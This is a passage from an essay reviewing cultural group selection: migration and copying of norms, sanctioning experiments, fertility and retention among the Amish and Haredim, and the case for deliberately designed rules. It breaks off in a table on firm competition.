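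Collins (2012), in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, doubts that this is group selection, since the norm can take over the receiving village only if individuals there gain by holding it. Smith makes the related point that copying and migration are ways of making decisions and involve no selection on biological fitness. Both are right about the mechanism. Outsiders' success helps the norm get past its tipping point, and after that it spreads because villagers gain by holding it. The process still counts as cultural group selection in the sense used here, because the norm spreads as a result of one group doing better than another.

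### Moving instead of copying

In 2009 Boyd and Richerson modelled people moving to more attractive societies. In their model, the outcome depends on whether newcomers adopt local norms faster than new migrants arrive.

If migrants adopt the norms of the society they join, the societies stay different. Most people end up with the more attractive norms, but the alternatives never disappear. Suppose 3% of a poorer society moves to a richer one each generation, and 1% of the richer society moves the other way, perhaps for marriage or work. Whatever their starting sizes, the two populations stop changing when the richer society is three times as large, since 1% of its population then equals 3% of the other's.

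If migration outruns assimilation, newcomers dilute the norm that attracted them. Suppose the attractive society starts with 1,000 people and the other with 10,000. Each generation, 1% of people leave the attractive society and 3% of people in the other society move to it. In the first generation, 300 newcomers join 990 remaining residents. If none of the newcomers or their children assimilate, the share of people who hold the attractive norm falls to 77%, then 62%, then 53%. A norm that needs 60% support to survive would collapse in the third generation. If each society started with 1,000 people, only 30 newcomers would arrive in the first generation, and residents would have much longer to win them over.

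Movement between groups is common. Hawks cites an estimate that 14% of marriages among Australian hunter-gatherers were between members of different tribes, and about 11% of the US population was foreign-born when Richerson and Boyd wrote their 2008 essay. They argued there that societies which attract migrants tend to be richer, less violent and less exploitative than the ones migrants leave. Their historical examples include the Mongols in China and the Goths in Rome, who largely adopted the culture of the peoples they ruled. Hawks finds these examples weak because conquerors from the steppe had no institutions of their own for running cities or taxing trade, so they could be expected to keep the ones they found. He adds that, by contrast, an earlier theory of Turchin's treats immigration into a successful empire as one of the forces that weaken its cohesion.

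People may also do best where the culture is familiar, whatever its merits. Lynch, Loehr and colleagues (2022) report in *Socio-cultural similarity with host population rather than ecological similarity predicts success* that cultural similarity to the hosts, not a familiar natural environment, predicted whether migrations succeeded. Newcomers who resemble their hosts are easier to assimilate, but if people settle mainly among groups like their own, migration has fewer differences in norms to act on.

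Norms for judging other people can also compete this way. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) models groups that each have their own standard for who deserves a good reputation, and these standards compete as people move between groups.

### Voting with their feet in a laboratory

In 2006 the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in which people chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes it in detail. The 84 participants played in sets of twelve for 30 rounds and chose a group at the start of each round. Each player then received 20 tokens and could put any number into their group's common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members.

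Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In the group with sanctions, a player could spend one of these to raise another member's earnings by one or cut them by three. After each round, all players saw what people in both groups had contributed and earned. If nobody used sanctions, each member earned 40 tokens in a group where nobody contributed and 52 in a group where everyone contributed everything.

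| | Group with sanctions | Group without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players, first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Average contribution, first round | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average earnings, first round | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Share of players, last round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.4 | 0 |

In the first round, free-riders in the group without sanctions earned the most, and in the second round more players copied them. As contributions in that group dwindled, so did the free-riders' earnings. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free-riders in the other group, and players began to move to the group with sanctions. Just over a quarter of those who switched went straight from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

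About 63% of newcomers also punished someone immediately after joining, although they would have earned more by leaving punishment to others. This looks like the assimilation that the 2009 model depends on. By the end, high contributors who punished earned under 2% less than those who did not, because hardly anyone was left to punish.

The result depended on the first people to choose punishment, some of whom were ready to contribute and to discipline others at their own expense. In *Voting with Feet*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2009) ran a version with punishment but no rewards and got much the same outcome. When they assigned players to groups that grew as the groups in the first version had, contributions were significantly lower. Groups of fixed size did about as well as these growing groups. When Gürerk offered a group with rewards only, cooperation began fairly high and then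 declined.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated Gürerk and colleagues' experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The results met all of their criteria for replication in five. The early reluctance to choose sanctions did not replicate, since between 53% and 69% of players chose them in the first round. In the last round, the figure ranged from 64% in Oxford to 97% in Zurich. In Oxford and Warsaw, players with sanctions contributed far more than those without but did not earn significantly more. Oxford's average contribution of 14.4 tokens would have brought each player about 48.6 tokens if nobody had used sanctions, but they earned 42.6, so sanctions used up most of the gain from cooperating.

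Groups may be able to avoid much of the cost of punishment. In *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, Fehr and Williams (2018) found that when people could move between groups and had a chance to agree on what counted as appropriate behaviour, beneficial sanctioning emerged quickly and little costly punishment was needed.

These experiments are good evidence that people will leave a group that works badly for one that works well, but the conditions were ideal. Moving was free, no group could turn anyone away, and participants could see both groups' earnings. The return on the common fund was the same for large and small groups, so nobody suffered when others left.

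### Seeing success, and misreading it

Outside the laboratory, people can see others' wealth more easily than their welfare. In a model of social inequality, Henrich and Boyd showed that groups with certain forms of unequal exchange may outcompete egalitarian ones even if people only copy whoever earns more. Suppose everyone in an equal society earns 9, while in an unequal one a tenth of the people earn 50 and the rest earn 6. The unequal society's average is 10.4, so an observer who compares averages, or who notices only the rich, will copy its norms even though nine in ten of its members earn a third less than people in the equal society.

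Migration corrects some of this, because migrants experience the society they chose. A poor person who moves to the unequal society is likely to earn 6, and may tell relatives at home or go back. People who copy from a distance don't get that warning.

Drinking norms are a case where people can disagree about how to measure a group's success. Collins describes a model by Boyd and Richerson in which people drink because they give too little weight to later harm, and puritan neighbours discourage them by disapproving. Puritan groups do better on average, so their norm can spread. Whether life is better in those groups depends on how much people mind the disapproval, which average income and health don't measure.

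Copying can also spread things that benefit nobody. Henrich and Boyd list suicide among the behaviours that people learn from successful or prestigious models. According to *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science*, traits learned from other people can spread like a virus, regardless of their effect on the people who carry them. *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms* notes that people can copy any norm they wish from successful outsiders, whether or not it helps the group. But it also mentions that such copying may have helped to spread early Christian norms of mutual aid.

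People who want to copy only what works have to guess what that is. A successful society has hundreds of norms, and even its members may not know which ones contribute to its success. After the Second World War, cargo cults in the Pacific built wooden control towers and performed military drills, hoping to obtain the wealth they had seen American soldiers enjoy. The Cultural Evolution Society cites these cults to caution that its model assumes people can easily see both norms and their payoffs.

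Hawks adds that institutions often work only as wholes. Courts and elections depend on most people being honest, and a relatively small amount of graft and violence subverted them in 1920s Chicago. A country that copies another's laws without the habits that support them may get little benefit, and its neighbours may conclude that the laws don't work. But he names Japan between 1860 and 1930 and Britain between 1700 and 1850 as countries that used foreign ideas well without mass immigration, so partial copying can succeed.

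### Closed borders and those left behind

A successful group may not want newcomers. If 1,000 people share an income of 50,000 from an oil field, each gets 50, but if 250 more join, each gets only 40. The members are better off if they close the border or admit workers without making them members. Either way, the group's norms stop gaining followers through migration, however attractive the group is. A group whose income rises in proportion to its numbers, like those in the 2006 experiment, has no such reason to keep people out. Migration therefore favours groups that are both attractive and open, but some groups are attractive partly because they keep newcomers out.

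The group that people are leaving can close its border too. In the 1950s thousands of East Germans moved to the West, and Gürerk and colleagues quote a 1955 magazine report of about 1,000 a day. In 1961 the East German government built a wall instead of adopting West German institutions.

Exit can also remove the people who sustain a group. The controls in the 2009 experiment showed how much depends on having a few members who will contribute and discipline others even when they lose by it. If such people leave a badly run village first, fewer people live under its bad norm, but the norm becomes more secure there because those most likely to change it have gone. Contributions in the group without sanctions did fall to almost nothing, although they usually fall in such games even when nobody can leave. In real villages, departures also leave fewer people to repair the dyke, an effect the experimenters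 ruled out. This harms the old, the poor and others who can't move.

### The norms that gain

Copying and migration favour norms whose results outsiders can see. A trader passing through can see safe streets and high wages, but may learn whether wives or servants are treated fairly only from people who have lived there.

Copying and joining successful groups also favour norms that bring quick benefits. A rule that leaves fields fallow makes its followers poorer this year but their children richer, so anyone who compares only this year's harvests will copy the village that overworks its soil. The sanctions in the 2006 experiment succeeded despite a shorter delay of this kind. They cost their users money for the first few rounds, but the founders kept using them. When Gürerk told new players how earlier groups had fared, they were less reluctant to join the group with punishment and wasted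 less on punishing. Records of what happened elsewhere can therefore help norms with slower benefits to spread.

Finally, the benefits have to go to members. If one village limits its fishing and the catch improves equally for everyone on the lake, its neighbours have no reason to join or copy it, because they already share the benefit. The benefit cancels out of the comparison between villages, just as g cancels out of the comparison within a village. By contrast, a village that pollutes the water downstream looks more successful than the villages it harms, and they may copy it.

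## What spreads when groups differ in birth rates and in how many members they keep?

A group can also spread because its members have many children and most of those children stay, even if it wins no wars, inspires no imitators and attracts no newcomers. Retention is the share of people raised in a group who stay in it as adults. Each generation, a group's size is multiplied by roughly half the number of children per woman times its retention, not counting people who join from outside. With six children per woman and 85% retention, a group grows to about two and a half times its size. With six children and 30% retention, it shrinks by about a tenth. With two children, it can't grow without converts, even if they all stay.

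### Births against departures

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, gives the share of a population that such a group can reach. Suppose that births and deaths alone would make group A grow d faster each year than group B. Each year a fraction m of A's members leave for B, and nobody moves the other way. If s is A's share of the combined population, then

ds/dt = s[d(1 − s) − m]

Births raise A's share because A grows faster than the combined population, but the effect weakens as A comes to make up most of that population. Departures lower the share at the constant rate m. The two balance when d(1 − s) = m, so A's long-run share is

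s = 1 − m/d

If d is 3 percentage points and m is 0.6%, A levels off at 80%, whatever its starting share. B never disappears, because people keep leaving A for B. If A starts at 1%, it takes about 180 years to reach 40%. If people leave only at about age 20, and 2% of A's members reach that age each year, an m of 0.6% means that 30% of A's young people leave.

Suppose births and deaths alone would make group A grow by 2% a year and group B by 1%, but 1.5% of A's members move to B each year. A then grows by 0.5% a year and B by more than 1%, so A makes up less and less of the total. A's share falls towards zero whenever the rate at which its members leave for B is greater than the gap between the two groups' growth rates from births and deaths, although A itself may keep growing.

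New members can keep such a group going. With d at 1 point and m at 2%, A would die out, but if 0.5% of B's members join A each year, A settles at about 28% of the population. In *Model predicts 'religiosity gene' will dominate society* (2011), a news report on his research, the economist Robert Rowthorn said that Catholics and Anglicans in Europe and North America lose more people than they convert, have too few births to make up the difference, and rely on immigration to maintain their numbers. He said that mainstream churches in parts of East Asia grow through conversion.

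### Traits that travel with large families

Rowthorn's 2011 model adds genes. He assumed that culture alone determines how many children people have, and that religious people have more. A hypothetical gene has no effect on fertility but makes its carriers more likely to become or remain religious. According to *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating*, believers in the model marry only believers, and people switch between belief and unbelief at four different rates, one for each combination of gene and upbringing.

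Rowthorn found that people who leave religion reduce its eventual share of the population and slow the spread of the gene. But if religious people keep having more children and marry mainly among themselves, the gene predominates in the end even when many people leave.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that religious adults raise 1.5 children each, other adults raise one, and children carry the gene if their parents do. Among the children of religious parents, 80% of carriers and 40% of non-carriers stay religious, and nobody converts to religion. Religious carriers then increase by 20% each generation (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2), while religious non-carriers decline by 40% (1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6). Secular people have just enough children to replace themselves, so their numbers grow only when people leave religion. In the long run, nearly everyone carries the gene but only 40% of people are religious, because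 for every two religious carriers there are three secular carriers who left religion or whose ancestors did.

A gene can spread because it is common among people with large families, even if it does nothing useful. Rowthorn called this cultural hitch-hiking. The same reasoning applies to any habit that children learn at home and keep for life, such as an accent or a style of cooking. If people who leave the group drop the habit, it can spread only as far as the group does.

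### The Amish, the Hutterites and the Haredim

The Amish are a Christian group in rural North America who restrict their use of modern technology. The Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies' *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that they numbered 421,200 in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. Cory Anderson, who studies them at Penn State, used records of more than 263,000 people, about 90% of the Amish population. He found that Amish women have an average of 6.1 children, against 1.5 for the United States, and that about 85% of people born Amish stay. Only 154 people joined from outside in 70 or 80 years. *Amish fertility in the United States*, by Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, checked these records against a national survey, identifying likely Amish respondents by their language, farming and lack of a telephone. Both sources gave just over six children per woman.

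At these rates the Amish population multiplies by about 2.6 each generation. The Amish could lose nearly two-thirds of their children to the outside world and still maintain their numbers.

Amish population growth may be slowing. The Young Center's figures imply growth of about 3.1% a year since 2017 but only 2.5% in the latest year, though a single year's estimate is weak evidence. Greksa (2021), in *Population Growth and Fertility Patterns in an Old Order Amish Settlement*, found that fertility in an Ohio settlement of 15,579 people fell by about 1.7 births per woman between 1924 and 2014. Shetler and Anderson (2025), in *Neighbors’ social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish*, expect close to a million Amish by 2050. Reaching a million by then would take growth of 3.6% a year, whereas growth of 2.5% to 3.1% would produce a population of 760,000 to 890,000.

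The Amish outnumber the Hutterites, who live mostly in Canada, several times over. According to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit The Earth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, studies of the Amish, the Hutterites and the Old Order Mennonites found eight to ten children per family in the early twentieth century and, more recently, about five. Some members of these groups now use contraception. Anderson's much larger data set suggests that five is too low, at least for the Amish.

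The Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox, population of Israel grows by about 4% a year, the highest rate of any population in a developed country, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (2022). By the institute's 2025 figures, which Israel National News reported, there are about 1.45 million Haredim, or 14.3% of Israelis. Haredi women have an average of 6.5 children, and 57% of Haredim are 19 or younger.

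These figures allow a rough test of the model. Jewish Virtual Library gives natural growth in 2020, meaning births minus deaths, as 4.2% for Haredim and 1.4% for other Israeli Jews, so d is 2.8 points. The Haredi population grew by about 4.1% a year between 2009 and 2020, close to its natural growth rate. That suggests a net loss of only about 0.1% of members a year, though migration and changes in how surveys identify Haredim could distort this estimate. At these rates, Haredim would go from 17% of Israeli Jews in 2020 to 31% in 2050, or 23% of all Israelis if Jews remain about three-quarters of the population. The official projection is 24.4% and the institute's is 22%, according to The Times of Israel's *There is a need for a new, equitable social contract*.

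The forecasts are close to what constant rates would produce. The model's long-run Haredi share, 96% of Israeli Jews, is much less reliable, because the rates would have to hold for about 150 years before the share reached even 90%.

### Kaufmann's forecast

In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued that this process would make the world more religious. Religious people have more children than secular people, and strict believers have more than moderate ones. If strict groups also keep enough of their children in the faith, they will grow as a share of any society where other people choose small families. The *Retrospective* compared his expectations with what happened over the following decade or so.

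| Group | Basis for expecting growth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US evangelical Protestants | Large families and high retention | A smaller share of each younger generation |
| US Hispanic Catholics | Immigration and large families | Fertility below replacement; under half of Hispanic teenagers identify as Catholic |
| Mormons | 30% growth per decade, reaching 63 million in 2080 | 18% growth, from 14.1 million in 2010 to 16.7 million in 2020 |
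| Amish, Hutterites and Old Order Mennonites | Very large families, few leavers | Still growing fast |
| Haredim in Israel | Very large families, few leavers | Still growing fast |

Kaufmann also pointed to Quiverfull, a small evangelical movement that encourages very large families. It had only tens of thousands of members, so even if it doubled every 18 years, it would be under 1% of the US population in 2100. The movement depended on a few leaders, and a central organisation closed in 2013 after its head resigned over an affair.

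His claim about birth rates has held up, but many of the groups have not kept their children as members. Religious families in Europe and the United States have had more children than secular ones for centuries, yet the secular share of the population has risen. In the terms of the model, m has been greater than d. If fertility alone decided which group grew, secularism would have died out in eighteenth-century France, where it first spread along with small families.

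The forecast is more accurate within religions. Where people can openly be atheists, moderate believers often drop out, so strict believers make up more of those who remain. The forecast may also hold worldwide, but for a reason the book largely leaves out. Many people without a religion live in East Asia, where birth rates are very low, while devout sub-Saharan Africa has the fastest-growing population of any region. The religious share of the world's population could therefore rise even as it fell in most countries, just as the contributors' share rose across the two villages combined while it fell in each.

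### Can low fertility last?

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models whether low fertility can last when children of large families tend to have large families themselves. In the model, people inherit a preference for a large or small family from their parents but learn an actual way of life by observing others, including their parents. At the start, 80% of people would prefer a small family, but fertility stays high because there are no small families to learn from. Once a few appear, their way of life spreads quickly and fertility falls. People who want many children even when they can see the alternative then make up a growing share of each generation, until fertility recovers. In the model, low fertility lasts only if people keep inventing new ways of life that attract those who resisted the earlier ones.

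Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, estimate the size of the recovery in fertility. The United Nations' population model assumes that fertility settles around a long-term average in countries that have completed the shift to small families. Collins and Page replaced that assumption by treating family size as a partly inherited trait, with genes accounting for 30% of the variation. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution. Under that distribution, if women have two children on average, the average child grows up in a family with three children, because large families contain more children. The gap is one child whatever the average, and 30% of it passes to the next generation. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation, or about 0.01 a year, however low it starts. By 2100, this model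 projects a world average of 2.21 children per woman instead of 1.82, and a population of 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that a model of this kind predicts that fertility will rise continually in rich countries, although it fell there over the previous half-century. The model has no term for changes in how many children people want.

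Their own model has two types of women, with high and low fertility. The high type has F daughters on average, and a fraction p of them become high-fertility women in turn. If nobody switches the other way, the high type dies out when

p × F < 1

This is the rule from the start of the section, with daughters in place of all children. The researchers also give an example in which people switch both ways. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom keep their mothers' type. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters, 25% of whom become high-fertility. The population then shrinks by about 1.3% each generation, and the high-fertility type ends up as about three-quarters of it. A norm of larger families can therefore spread to most of a population even as that population shrinks.

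The link between parents' and children's family size is also less stable than a fixed 30% suggests. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France the link was only about half as strong among women born in the 1960s as in the generation born in the late 1920s. Vogl, an economist, argues that the link breaks down when fertility first begins to fall, because better-educated and more skilled parents go from having more children than others to having fewer, and that it strengthens again later. The breakdown makes it easier for fertility to fall, and the later strengthening slows the decline.

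The outcome depends on whether any large group keeps p × F above 1. The Amish and the Haredim do so today, but both groups are small. The Amish would have to double about three times to reach 1% of the US population, which would take nearly 70 years at their recent average growth rate and require their birth rate to hold up throughout.

### Why the rates change

Most groups with high birth rates have not kept them. Arenberg and colleagues studied 48 mainly developing countries that account for 60% of the world's births. In 46 of them, later generations of women had fewer children by age 30. In India, fertility fell in all 16 groups they compared, which were defined by combinations of region, religion, schooling, and urban or rural residence. Among American women, completed family size fell by about 20% between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, whether or not they attended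 religious services. In all these cases, fertility could fall without children leaving their parents' group, because the group's own norm had changed.

Population forecasts have been wrong before because birth rates changed. Some Israelis once feared that higher Muslim birth rates would end the country's Jewish majority, but Muslim fertility later fell below Jewish fertility.

Wealth, work and land also affect birth rates, though not always as expected. Farmland is becoming harder for the Amish to find and afford, and the Amish subgroups with the fewest farmers have the lowest fertility and retention. Leaving farming may weaken Amish norms, or the least committed families may be the first to leave. Amish America's *Lancaster County Amish* reports that in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, families did not get smaller as the share of men who farm steadily fell. Ynet's *Israel’s high birth rate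 masks deep socioeconomic challenges, experts warn* reports that Haredi women had 7.2 children on average in 2000 and 6.5 in 2022. That drop was smaller than expected, given that the government cut child allowances over the same period and the share of Haredi women in work rose from 47% to 81%.

Laws can also change how many members a group keeps. Amish children may leave school before the age of 16, and some campaigners want to end that exemption. Longer schooling among outsiders might lead more of them to leave the community. But a state cannot easily keep fertility high by force. Saudi Arabia's birth rate fell even though the country banned oral contraceptives in 1975, restricted them until 1996 and gave men legal authority over their daughters and wives.

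Retention can also rise. The anthropologist Henry Harpending and the physicist Gregory Cochran reported that the share of young Amish who leave fell from 18–24% to 10–15%. They argued that people whose temperament doesn't suit Amish life leave and take their genes with them, so each generation fits the life better. Their argument resembles Rowthorn's model, but readers of the *Retrospective* suggested a simpler explanation, that the outside world has become less appealing.

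### Norms that raise births and keep children

A group with low m and high d usually has norms that produce both. Among the Amish, people gain a standing through marriage and a first child that they cannot get any other way. Preachers take the biblical instruction to be fruitful literally, and Amish women marry at about 21. Families hold church services in one another's homes, visit constantly and limit telephone use, so most of the people a child knows well hold the same norms.

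Neighbours seem to influence family size, but only in some groups. Shetler and Anderson compared 5,706 Amish households in Holmes County, Ohio. Living near church leaders was linked to larger families among couples who had finished having children in strict denominations and couples still having children in lenient ones, but not among the other two groups. Families may also choose where to live partly because of their religious commitment, so the pattern doesn't prove that neighbours influence how many children couples have.

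Separation from outsiders keeps a group's children in, but it also keeps converts out. The lack of converts hardly matters to a group with six children per woman. A church with 1.5 children per woman would shrink by at least a quarter every generation if it cut itself off, so it does better with norms that make joining easy. Strict separation therefore spreads only when combined with large families and a thorough upbringing in the group's norms.

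Norms that spread through high birth rates and retention don't have to make life better. Migration tends to favour groups in which people are better off, but Haredi society has grown faster than any other population in the developed world while its members' incomes have fallen behind those of other Israelis. Poverty may even help to hold a group together if members depend on one another for support. But fast-growing groups are not always badly off. Anderson estimates that the Amish live a few years longer than the average American. Members may stay because they are content or because leaving would mean losing their family, friends and work, and the group grows equally fast in either case.

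## Did competition between groups produce these norms, or did people design them?

A norm that serves a group well may have spread because groups without it lost wars, shrank or disappeared, or because the group's members saw a problem and agreed on a rule to solve it. Either process can produce the same rule, so we can't tell which one produced a norm just from the fact that it helps the group. Critics of cultural group selection mostly accept that groups compete, but doubt that competition explains much of what norms require.

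### Three versions of the theory

The dispute is hard to settle partly because supporters have put forward several theories under one name. Smith separates three of them, which make different predictions about how people behave.

The version of cultural group selection that Smith calls maladaptive relies on blind copying. In an example he takes from Richerson and Boyd, a religious group whose members help one another lives beside a non-religious group whose members do not. Migrants take up whichever habit is common where they settle. The believers are altruists in the strict sense, because people who drop the faith do better than they do. There are always some who drop it, but conformity keeps them from taking over, and the religious group outcompetes its neighbour.

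The normative version relies instead on punishment, which stabilises norms by making it in people's interest to cooperate. In 2017 Boyd wrote that the theory predicts norms that benefit groups and rest on self-interest, not that people will be altruists. But this version needs people to punish a breach because it is a breach, even when the norm is useless.

Smith's third version, which he calls mechanism-neutral, includes no claim about psychology. In this version, burdensome institutions, such as the ultrasocial traits in Turchin's simulation, last because societies that drop them lose to societies that keep them. If the competition stopped, the institutions would probably become simpler and less burdensome. In the other two versions, cooperation is stable inside each group, so it could outlast the competition that spread it.

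| Explanation | Why people follow the norm | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Blind copying | Most people, or prestigious people, do | People copy cooperation even when it costs them |
| Punishment | Others would punish them | People punish any breach, whether or not they gain by it; many norms are useless or harmful |
| Rivalry | Left open | Costly institutions decay when rivals disappear |
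| Deliberate design | The people who can enforce it want it | Norms change soon after conditions or power change, with or without rival groups |

### Rules that people make on purpose

The last row of the table shows the main alternative to cultural group selection. In *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017) argue that rules reflect who can enforce their preferences, and how far those people's interests overlap with everyone else's. They assume that people can tell how others' behaviour affects them and use rewards, punishment and deception to get the behaviour they want, and that some people are much better placed to do this than others. By contrast, most models of cultural group selection assume that all people lose equally by punishing others, and that punishers have no personal interest in what the norm requires.

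Among people of roughly equal power, this process should produce rules that benefit most of them. The standard example comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were overfishing their waters and quarrelling. Over about ten years of trial and error, they worked out a system that assigned fishing spots at random and made everyone switch regularly. The system gave fishers a reason to watch one another. The community dealt with violators in the coffee house, through social pressure and occasionally threats of violence. Nobody conquered Alanya or moved there for its rules, and the fishers did not copy a more successful village.

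People in small societies can also explain what their rules are for. After a Cheyenne man borrowed a horse without permission, the chiefs settled the resulting quarrel and announced that nobody could borrow horses without asking. Anyone who tried to keep a borrowed horse would be whipped.

Where power is unequal, the rules would be expected to favour the powerful. The anthropologist Edmund Leach found both equal and unequal societies among the Kachin of highland Burma. People in networks of equal villages owed their headmen no tribute, while in networks under a single chief, villagers unrelated to the chief had to give up a hind leg of every four-footed animal they killed. Rules would also be expected to change when power does. After younger men among the Suri of East Africa acquired guns and wealth, older men and ritual leaders lost control of the rules that kept order.

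People can also design rules that reward those who enforce them, which addresses the weak point in explanations that rely on punishment. Smith notes that in many systems for managing shared resources, the people who catch offenders keep the fines. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016) propose that the human ability to negotiate such rules was a key driver of the move from small societies to very large ones. Glowacki, in *The emergence of locally adaptive institutions*, similarly argues that East African herding peoples built their institutions to respond to changing circumstances.

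These cases show that people can make rules that benefit a group without any competition between groups. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because they were chosen to illustrate the argument, and Ostrom also described communities that failed to create workable rules. Most of Alanya's fishers could meet in one place, which the members of a large tribe cannot. The fishers also presumably relied on ideas older than the fishing crisis, such as drawing lots and expecting neighbours to back a fisher whose turn somebody has taken, and competition between groups may have helped to spread those ideas.

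### Do people copy cooperation blindly?

Blind copying is the easiest of the three versions to test in a laboratory, but experiments have given it little support. In experiments that Smith reviews, players who could see others' choices and earnings used that information to raise their own earnings. The players who earned most were the most selfish, so copying them reduced cooperation. *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* reports an online game in which contributions were more consistent with copying high earners than with copying the majority or prestigious people. Even that effect was small compared with the players' general willingness to cooperate.

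*Societal background influences social learning in cooperative decision making* compared 540 people in China and the United Kingdom and found systematic differences in how they learned from others in cooperation games. A conformist instinct that worked the same way everywhere would not produce those differences.

Players may not be thinking much about each other. Contributions to a common fund often start high and then collapse. Fair-minded players may stop giving once others let them down, or confused players may gradually learn that they earn more by keeping their money. Most experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they show players both their groupmates' choices and their own earnings. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two kinds of information in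 an experiment with 616 Swiss participants and concluded that the decline was driven more by players learning what earned them money.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people copy cooperation regardless of what they lose by it. It is weaker evidence about norms that people grow up with, because a player in one of these games finds out within minutes what selfishness earns, whereas someone who has kept her word all her life may never learn what she would have gained by breaking it. The results don't count against the other two versions, because neither depends on blind copying.

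### Do people punish any breach?

*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people punish whatever departs from the local norm, in which case a group of defectors should punish cooperators. Its two experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The experiments varied whether most of a participant's partners cooperated or defected. Participants punished defectors more when cooperation was common, as we would expect if people punish departures from the norm. But when defection was common, they punished cooperators much less often than they punished defectors when cooperation was common. They also punished cooperators more when most people cooperated, which is the reverse of what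 defenders of the majority would do.

Smith reaches a similar conclusion from experiments that tested whether people punish for the sake of punishing or for later gain. People punished selectively, in ways likely to raise their own future payoffs.

But a series of selfish partners in a laboratory does not create a norm of selfishness. The participants had presumably learned long before that cheating a partner is wrong, and they may have been enforcing that norm against the selfish partners. A fairer test would need a community where people have for years expected one another to do something harmful.

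Comparisons between societies come closer to that, though they are hard to interpret. In a survey of 60 cultures, people everywhere considered much the same things good, including helping kin, helping the group, returning favours and bravery. Smith takes this as evidence against the claim that punishment can hold any norm in place. He concedes that groups with antisocial norms may have disappeared, in which case competition would have produced the uniformity.

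### Four peoples in Kenya

Handley and Mathew studied herders from nine Kenyan clans to test cultural group selection. As the theory predicts, the herders were more willing to endorse helping strangers from culturally similar groups. Cultural difference and distance together explained 18% of the variation in their answers. Adding differences between respondents, stories and local groups raised that to 57%.

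But similar norms and cooperation may share a cause, such as trade or intermarriage, even if no group has ever displaced another. Handley and Mathew reply that raiding norms, which best predicted cooperation, were the least correlated with distance (0.63). That weakens distance as an explanation, but enemy peoples may still develop different rules about raiding because they are enemies.

They also measured what people said should happen in a story, which may differ from what they would do. Smith gives the example of the Mukogodo, who say they prefer sons, probably because their higher-status neighbours do, but invest more in their daughters.

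Handley and Mathew use Turkana raiding norms to argue against the design account. In one Turkana area, raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace. Yet the norms encourage raids on other ethnic groups while forbidding raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana. If people made norms to suit themselves, they should have extended the ban to other groups long ago.

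This is a good argument, but it can be answered from Singh and colleagues' account. A rule needs someone to enforce it. Turkana men can beat or fine another Turkana, but neither they nor a rival people can reliably punish the other's raiders, and a people that gave up raiding alone would go on losing cattle. Self-interested people would therefore make peace only where they can enforce it. The Rendille, whose elders have a friendship with the Samburu, refrain from raiding them, which looks like a peace of this kind.

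The design account is weaker at explaining how enforcement came to reach a million people who have no central government. Competition between ethnic groups would explain it, since a people whose members stopped robbing each other would have had more men and cattle for fighting other groups. But Handley and Mathew acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether competition spread these norms directly or shaped a human psychology that leads people to invent them.

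### One people, many villages

Researchers who compare one village from each of several societies can't separate the effects of a people's norms from the effects of the village's circumstances. In 2011 the anthropologists Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace addressed this by running cooperation games in 16 villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. Cooperation varied widely between villages, which Lamba and Mace attributed to demography and local ecology. If villages with the same broad culture differ that much, some of the differences researchers have found between societies may have nothing to do with norms.

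Henrich, Richerson and colleagues (2012), who had done much of the earlier work comparing societies, replied that the findings extended their own. They too had found that communities within a society differ and that behaviour depends on context. They also pointed out that individual characteristics could not explain all the differences between the villages.

Those remaining differences could reflect village norms or conditions that nobody measured, such as a dry well or a recent feud. The study is evidence against treating a whole people as one uniform group on which selection acts, but not against competition between villages, if villages have lasting norms of their own. However, Smith cites studies in which cooperation among foragers changed within a single generation. If norms change that quickly, war between groups can do little to select among them.

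### Firms under pressure

Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, studied the effect of competition in modern economies, with firms as the groups. A firm needs its employees to make some personal sacrifices for it, and can fail if they don't. They reasoned that tougher competition should spread more cooperative norms, which they measured with a standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted. Earlier research links answers to this question to cooperative behaviour. All four of their tests supported the prediction.

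| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US survey, 2004 | 614 workers in 107 industries | 10 points more competition went with 1.9 points more trust |
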